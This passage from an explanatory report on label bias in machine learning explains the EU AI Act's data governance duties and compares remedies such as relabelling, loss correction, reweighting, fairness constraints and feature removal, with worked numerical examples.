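Neither experiment included demographic groups, and all the errors were random changes within one class. A randomly mislabelled nine stands out because most similar images have the right label. If annotators mislabel every post that uses a certain expression, the wrong labels are consistent and the model can learn them as a rule. The method also starts from the model's mistakes on test items, so it needs test labels without the same bias. For now, it is better suited to finding individual errors to recheck than to testing a dataset for label bias.

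### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the data used to develop high-risk AI systems, such as those used in hiring. Providers' data governance must cover annotation, labelling and assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure. Providers must also examine the data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate them. The article doesn't prescribe a test or set a maximum difference in error rates between groups.

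These duties don't apply yet because an amendment postponed them when it came into force on 27 July 2026 (reproduced in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Mills (2026) reports in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* that the data governance duties are unchanged and will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the date is 2 August 2028. The Commission can limit these duties for some products if other EU laws already provide at least the same protection.

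Most of the tests above require knowing which group each person belongs to. Article 4a of the amended AI Act (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026) allows providers of high-risk systems to process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. Providers must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the sensitive data, not share it with other parties, and delete it once they have corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. These conditions could make it harder to use an outside auditor or repeat an audit later.

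The amendment extends this permission to organisations that use high-risk systems, and to providers and users of other AI systems, if the possible biases could cause similar harm. It doesn't require them to look for bias.

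## Training a model on labels known to be biased

A test can establish that labels are biased without giving anyone the right ones. A developer can still train on them, but every remedy relies on some outside knowledge. From most to least demanding, the main ones are:

1. Relabel the doubtful items, which requires the right answers.
2. Model the error, which requires knowing how often each group's labels are wrong and in which direction.
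3. Reweight the data, which requires knowing how the groups' true base rates compare.
4. Constrain the model to meet a fairness criterion, which requires knowing that the best model would meet it.
5. Drop features, which requires knowing in which direction a feature is related to the true outcome.

The online course illustrates all five. Groups A and B both have a true completion rate of 30%, but a third of B's finishers are recorded as dropouts, so B's recorded completion rate is 20%.

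### Relabelling

If the course's activity logs show who finished, the provider should check B's 800 recorded dropouts and correct the 100 wrong labels. Without such evidence, it could use a model to look for the errors. *Mitigating Label Bias in Machine Learning* (2023) proposes doing this with confident learning. In the version that Parikh and colleagues describe, a model predicts labels for items it hasn't trained on, and the method flags each item for which the model confidently predicts a label other than the recorded one. A prediction counts as confident if its probability is at least the average probability that the model gives to that class across the items recorded as belonging to it.

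This can fail badly when the label errors depend on the group. Suppose the provider's model uses each student's test score and group. The method's thresholds would be a predicted probability of about 38% for finishing and 79% for dropping out. The model gives A's high scorers a 50% chance of finishing and B's only 33%, because it was trained on labels affected by the lost certificates. The method would flag 333 labels, including those of A's 250 high-scoring dropouts. All 333 are correct, and the method would miss all 100 wrong labels. A dataset with one yes-or-no feature is an extreme case, but Parikh and colleagues saw a milder form of the problem. They shrank the outlines in photos of women and used confident learning to estimate the direction of the error. The estimate was −6.1% when half the outlines were wrong but only −2.9% when all of them were.

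### Correcting for known error rates

If the developer knows the error rates, they can change the loss, the penalty that a model tries to minimise during training. Wang and colleagues do this in their work on group-dependent label noise. Let L⁺ be the penalty for a prediction if the true label is positive, and L⁻ the penalty if it is negative. The corrected penalties are

recorded positive: [(1 − ε⁻) × L⁺ − ε⁺ × L⁻] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)

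recorded negative: [(1 − ε⁺) × L⁻ − ε⁻ × L⁺] / (1 − ε⁺ − ε⁻)

with each group's own error rates. On average, these equal the penalties that the true labels would have given. In group B, ε⁺ is a third and ε⁻ is zero, so each recorded finisher counts as 1.5 finishers and minus half a dropout. The 200 recorded finishers then count as 300, and the 800 recorded dropouts as 700, which are the true numbers.

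Wang and colleagues also correct the fairness constraint. They estimate a group's real true positive rate as (1 − ε⁺) times the recorded true positive rate plus ε⁺ times the recorded false positive rate. This relies on their assumption that a model's output tells us nothing about the truth beyond the recorded label. If the provider admits every high scorer, the estimate for B is 2/3 × 83% + 1/3 × 42%, or 69%, when the real rate is 83%. Sharma and Deshpande (2023), in *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, use a relation that suits this case better:

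recorded TPR = P(Y* = 1 | Ỹ = 1) × TPR + P(Y* = 0 | Ỹ = 1) × FPR

TPR and FPR are the actual true and false positive rates. Every recorded finisher did finish, so the recorded rate of 83% needs no correction.

Adriaensen and colleagues write the assumed error as a short program in ProbLog, a language for logical rules with probabilities attached. For example, a rule could give each student who finishes a positive label unless the partner site loses the certificate, which happens to a third of B's finishers. During training, a neural network estimates each student's chance of finishing, and the program converts it into the chance of a positive label. For a student at B, an estimate of 90% becomes 60%. The algorithm adjusts the network until the converted estimates fit the recorded labels. The developer can then discard the program and use the network alone.

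The error rates have to come from outside knowledge or a small set of clean labels, because different error rates can produce the same recorded share of positives. If 60% of the recorded labels are positive, the true share could be 90% with a third of the positives recorded as negative, or it could equally be 60% with no errors. In simulations with a true error rate of 30%, small mistakes in the assumed error rate did little harm.

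Adriaensen and colleagues also tested the method on real errors. On the student exam data, a program that assumed annotators never marked a failing student as passing did better than one that allowed for errors in both directions. Only 149 students had failed, so the second program may have estimated that error rate poorly. Another test used celebrity photos labelled for whether the person's mouth was slightly open, for which cleaned labels exist. Errors in the original labels were associated with smiling, blur and high cheekbones. Training on the cleaned labels raised the F1 score, which penalises both missed positives and false alarms, by about 10%. Modelling the errors recovered part of this gain, and modelling all three associations worked much better than modelling any one alone.

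### When the errors depend on severity

A lost certificate can happen to any student, but a doctor is more likely to miss a mild case of a disease than a severe one. Mikhaeil, Gelman and Greengard (2024), in *Hierarchical Bayesian Models to Mitigate Systematic Disparities in Prediction with Proxy Outcomes*, build this into a model of diabetes. A Bayesian measurement model treats the true outcome as an unobserved quantity and uses prior knowledge for whatever the data can't determine. Here the unobserved quantity is severity, u:

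has diabetes if u ≥ 0

has a diagnosis if u ≥ t + e

The threshold t is higher for people without health insurance, who need worse symptoms before they get a diagnosis. The small random amount e allows for differences such as how readily someone visits a doctor. In this model, nobody gets a diagnosis by mistake.

Diagnoses alone can't determine t, so the researchers used published estimates that 29% of uninsured Americans with diabetes are undiagnosed, compared with 16% of insured ones. They tested the model on a national health survey that had also measured blood sugar. Ordinary regressions trained on diagnoses underestimated everyone's risk. The measurement model's predictions closely matched those of a model trained on the blood sugar results. This is good evidence because the label errors are real. However, the case is unusually favourable because other researchers had already estimated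 how often diagnoses are missing.

Mikhaeil and colleagues also simulated arrests as a proxy for crime. Their model was almost as accurate as one trained on the true outcomes, but they had centred its priors on the true values. When they gave it the wrong relationship between policing and crime, its errors again varied with how heavily a neighbourhood was policed. No one can measure that relationship directly, but a developer can at least try several plausible values and see how much the predictions change, or use wide priors so that the predictions reflect the uncertainty.

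### Learning an annotation style

In image segmentation, a developer may know which group has the better outlines without knowing any error rates. Parikh and colleagues' method trains a network to learn a separate annotation style for each group. It scales and shifts the network's internal features by amounts that depend on the group. When the network outlines a new image, it always uses the style of the group with the better labels. A variant also ignores the edges of the other group's outlines during training, where most errors occur.

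The table shows how much the groups differ, in percentage points, in overlap with the reference outlines. Overlap is the area two outlines share divided by the total area they cover together.

| Method | Faces, half of women's outlines shrunk | Faces, all of women's outlines shrunk | Cells | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 5.5 | 21.0 | 4.4 | 19.6 |
| A loss designed for random label noise | 6.6 | 21.3 | 3.9 | 14.6 |
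| Separate styles, researchers choose the reference group | 0.5 | 8.9 | 3.6 | 6.7 |
| Separate styles, automatic choice | 4.2 | 16.1 | 3.2 | 6.2 |

When half of the women's outlines were wrong, none of eight standard alternatives narrowed the gap. The alternatives included fairness penalties and methods that stop a network from distinguishing the groups. For the cell images, however, two fairness penalties worked about as well as separate styles.

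The researchers injected the errors in the face images. The other two datasets contain real differences in how people draw outlines, but the researchers decided which images got which style. They tinted some of the cell images to create a group and gave that group the coarser outlines. For half of the skin lesion images that show darker skin, they used outlines from annotators who drew loosely. The method therefore still needs to be tested on bias that the researchers did not introduce.

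The method also needs a group with reasonably good labels. The automatic version picks the group on which the network makes smaller errors early in training, but that group's images may just be easier. If every group's labels are biased, the network will reproduce the bias of whichever group it uses as the reference.

### Reweighting

Reweighting gives some examples more weight than others without changing their labels. Jiang and Nachum (2019), in *Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning*, consider this a legal advantage, because training on altered labels could count as using falsified data. Their method assumes that the true labels satisfy a fairness criterion, such as equal base rates, and that the recorded labels are as close to the true ones as the amount of bias allows. Closeness here means low KL divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions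 differ.

If the criterion is equal base rates, it follows that the bias divides the odds of a positive label by the same factor for everyone in a group. The developer can undo this by giving the group's positive examples more weight. To raise B's weighted base rate from 20% to 30%, each positive needs a weight of

(0.3/0.7) / (0.2/0.8) = 1.71

relative to a negative. Jiang and Nachum's algorithm finds the weight by repeatedly training a model, comparing the group's rate of positive predictions with the overall rate, and adjusting. In the course example, with B as the only protected group, it would settle on a slightly higher weight of about 1.9.

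Randomly lost certificates don't fit the assumption, because they reduce everyone's chance of a positive label by a third, which doesn't divide everyone's odds by the same constant.

| True chance of finishing | Recorded | After weighting positives by 1.71 | After correcting for the error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 60% | 72% | 90% |
| 50% | 33% | 46% | 50% |
| 10% | 7% | 11% | 10% |

For someone with a 90% chance, weighting recovers less than half of the loss. It does better on yes-or-no decisions. If the provider admits anyone with a predicted chance of at least 50%, a model trained on the uncorrected records admits B's applicants only if their true chance is at least 75%. Weighting lowers that threshold to about 55%.

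The assumption suits errors caused by a stricter standard. In the diabetes model, apart from the small random amount e, a higher threshold for diagnosis divides everyone's odds by the same factor. If that factor is 1.71, a person with a 90% chance of having the disease has an 84% chance of a diagnosis, and weighting restores the 90%. A developer should therefore ask whether positives go missing at random or because someone applies a stricter standard before choosing a correction.

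The assumption about base rates matters even more, and the records look the same whether or not it holds. If B's true rate is 20%, the recorded labels are correct and weighting adds bias, so a student with a true chance of 60% would get a prediction of 72%.

Equal recorded rates don't prove that the labels are sound either. *Recovering from Biased Data* (Blum and Stangl, 2019) gives an example in which a quarter of group B are truly positive. Half of these positives are labeled negative, and two-thirds of the true negatives are missing from the dataset. Of 1,000 people in group B, the dataset would contain 125 recorded positives and 375 recorded negatives. The recorded rate is still 25%, so reweighting changes nothing.

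Jiang and Nachum tested their method on five benchmark datasets, but they scored it on the recorded labels. On the Adult data, it reduced the difference in positive prediction rates from 0.117 to 0.004 and raised the error rate from 14.2% to 16.5%. Neither change shows whether the model got better at predicting the true labels. In another test, Jiang and Nachum relabelled a random 20% of the training images in a set of handwritten digits as "2". Accuracy on the true labels was 88.2% with ordinary training, 96.2% with their method, and 97.9% with training on the true labels. In this test, they had introduced the errors themselves and gave the method the correct share of twos, 10%, as its target.

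### Which fairness constraints recover the best model

A fairness constraint usually lowers a model's accuracy on the labels it learns from. Blum and Stangl proved that when those labels are biased, a constraint can make the model more accurate on the true ones. Their model of label bias makes these assumptions:

- Only B's labels contain errors, and only in one direction. Each true positive becomes a negative with probability ν, whatever the person's features.
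- The best possible classifier accepts the same share of each group.
- That classifier is wrong about a share η of each group, and its mistakes are spread evenly.
- The developer has unlimited data and can use a different rule for each group.

Under these assumptions, the developer should look at all the classifiers with equal true positive rates on the recorded labels and pick the one with the fewest recorded errors. This will be the best classifier for the true labels if the errors are not too common. The original theorem has two inequalities and also covers people missing from the data. With label errors alone, they reduce to

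ν < (1 − 2η) / (2r(1 − η))

where r is B's share of the population. When B is at most a third of the population and η is below a quarter, this holds for any ν below 1.

Suppose groups A and B are the same size, and half the applicants in each are strong. 70% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones actually finish a course, so η is 30% and the best rule accepts only the strong ones. But 40% of B's finishers are wrongly labeled as not finishing, so only 42% of B's strong applicants are recorded as finishing. The table shows how often three rules disagree with the recorded labels.

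| Rule | Group A | Group B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept strong applicants from both groups | 30% | 38% | 34% |
| Accept strong applicants from A and nobody from B | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Accept nobody | 50% | 30% | 40% |

Ordinary training would reject everyone in B, because that rule has the fewest recorded errors. Requiring equal true positive rates prevents this, since a model that rejects all of B would also have to reject all of A. Accepting the strong applicants from both groups then has the fewest recorded errors. In this example, ordinary training fails once ν passes 29%, while training with the constraint works up to 57%.

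Equalized odds also requires equal false positive rates, so it excludes the best rule. On the recorded labels, that rule's false positive rate is 30% for A but 41% for B, because many of B's recorded dropouts are strong applicants who finished.

Blum and Stangl also say that demographic parity, or equal acceptance rates, is inadequate. In their counterexample, people are missing from the dataset, which changes the acceptance rates. Wrong labels don't change these rates, so the best rule still meets the constraint when label errors are the only problem. Sharma and Deshpande later worked out exactly when demographic parity recovers the best classifier. If nobody is missing, their condition reduces to the same inequality as for equal true positive rates. This agrees with Liao and Naghizadeh's finding that demographic parity is robust to this kind of error.

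Later papers describe the theorem inconsistently. Wang and colleagues say in one place that it concerns noise that is uniform across groups and in another, correctly, that it covers noise in a single group.

The direction of the errors explains why Wang and colleagues reach a much more pessimistic conclusion. In their theorem, the groups are identical except that one group's labels have errors in both directions. Some of that group's recorded positives are actually negatives, which a good model rejects, so the group's recorded true positive rate is too low. A model that applies the same rule to both groups can match their recorded rates only by accepting actual positives and actual negatives equally often, which makes it useless. To test this, they flipped 30% of women's labels in the Adult data in both directions. Requiring equal true positive rates reduced accuracy from 80% to 73% for men,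 whose labels were untouched, and from 92% to 88% for women. Developers should therefore check that the recorded positives are reliable before using this constraint.

Sharma and Deshpande extend the theorem to cases where some people are harder to classify than others. If the model may decline to judge uncertain cases, their result holds for any data distribution, but the guarantee then applies only to the people whom the best such model would judge. Repeated bias is harder to correct. If each stage of a process removes 20% of the remaining positive labels in the example, 49% are gone after three stages and 59% after four, which exceeds the limit of 57%.

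All these results are mathematical and assume that the best classifier already meets the constraint on the true data. If the groups really differ, the constraint may force the model away from the best classifier, just as reweighting may add bias.

### Leaving features out

*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, by Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel, shows that adding features can make a model's predictions worse when the label is a proxy for the true outcome. Developers often include every feature they have, expecting the model to ignore the useless ones. They should drop a feature if, among people who are alike on the other features, it is correlated with the proxy in one direction and with the true outcome in the other. They should also drop a feature that has no correlation with the true outcome. The proof assumes that the prediction changes linearly with the feature.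 If the label errors are independent random noise, more features generally help.

The main example is a neighbourhood's level of policing. Suppose two people were each arrested four times last year. One lives where 40% of offences lead to an arrest, so four arrests suggest about 10 offences. The other lives where 20% do, so four arrests suggest about 20. Suppose also that people's offending tends to drift back towards an average of 10 offences a year.

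| | Heavily policed area | Lightly policed area |
|---|---|---|
| Arrests last year | 4 | 4 |
| Likely offences last year | 10 | 20 |
| Expected offences next year | 10 | 15 |
| Expected arrests next year | 4 | 3 |

A model that predicts arrests from past arrests and neighbourhood will correctly rate the first person as more likely to be arrested, even though that person is expected to commit fewer offences. A model that uses only past arrests gives both people the same score, which is closer to the truth about their offending.

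Zanger-Tishler and colleagues found this pattern in a simulation. Adding the neighbourhood always improved predictions of arrests, but worsened predictions of behaviour when the neighbourhood had little influence on behaviour. They then used 25,918 cases of people arrested for felonies in a large US county from 2013 to 2019, with real data on later arrests but simulated offences. Leaving out the neighbourhood improved predictions of offending if people in heavily policed areas offended less than others of the same age with the same number of arrests, and worsened them if they offended sufficiently more. Because the offences were simulated, the study doesn't establish which model that county should use.

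The researchers also returned to the task of choosing patients for extra care, using cost as a proxy for need. They trained two models to predict cost, one with all 150 predictors and one with 128, leaving out past costs and demographic details. At every programme size, the smaller model found more patients who had at least three chronic conditions in the following year. It also selected more Black patients. The cost label's distortion comes from real healthcare, but the released dataset is synthetic, designed to resemble the original records.

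The diabetes survey provides a test on real label errors. Among people whose other features were the same, those without insurance were less likely to have a diagnosis, and a regression trained on diagnoses was less accurate when it included insurance status. The measurement model did better than the regression without insurance status, because it could use that feature to estimate who was likely to be undiagnosed.

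In the course example, the feature to drop is the group. Without it, the model predicts that 42% of high scorers and 8% of low scorers finish, while the true rates are 50% and 10%. Dropping the group halves the average squared error in the predicted rates, but it makes the predictions for group A, which were correct, too low.

A developer usually can't calculate a feature's correlation with the true outcome from the recorded data. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues suggest collecting true labels for a small part of the population. Even a sample too small to train a model can be large enough to compare models with different sets of features. When no true labels are available, the developer can simulate them under a range of plausible assumptions and check whether the same features should be removed under each one. The researchers advise particular caution with features that have no obvious direct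 connection to the risk.
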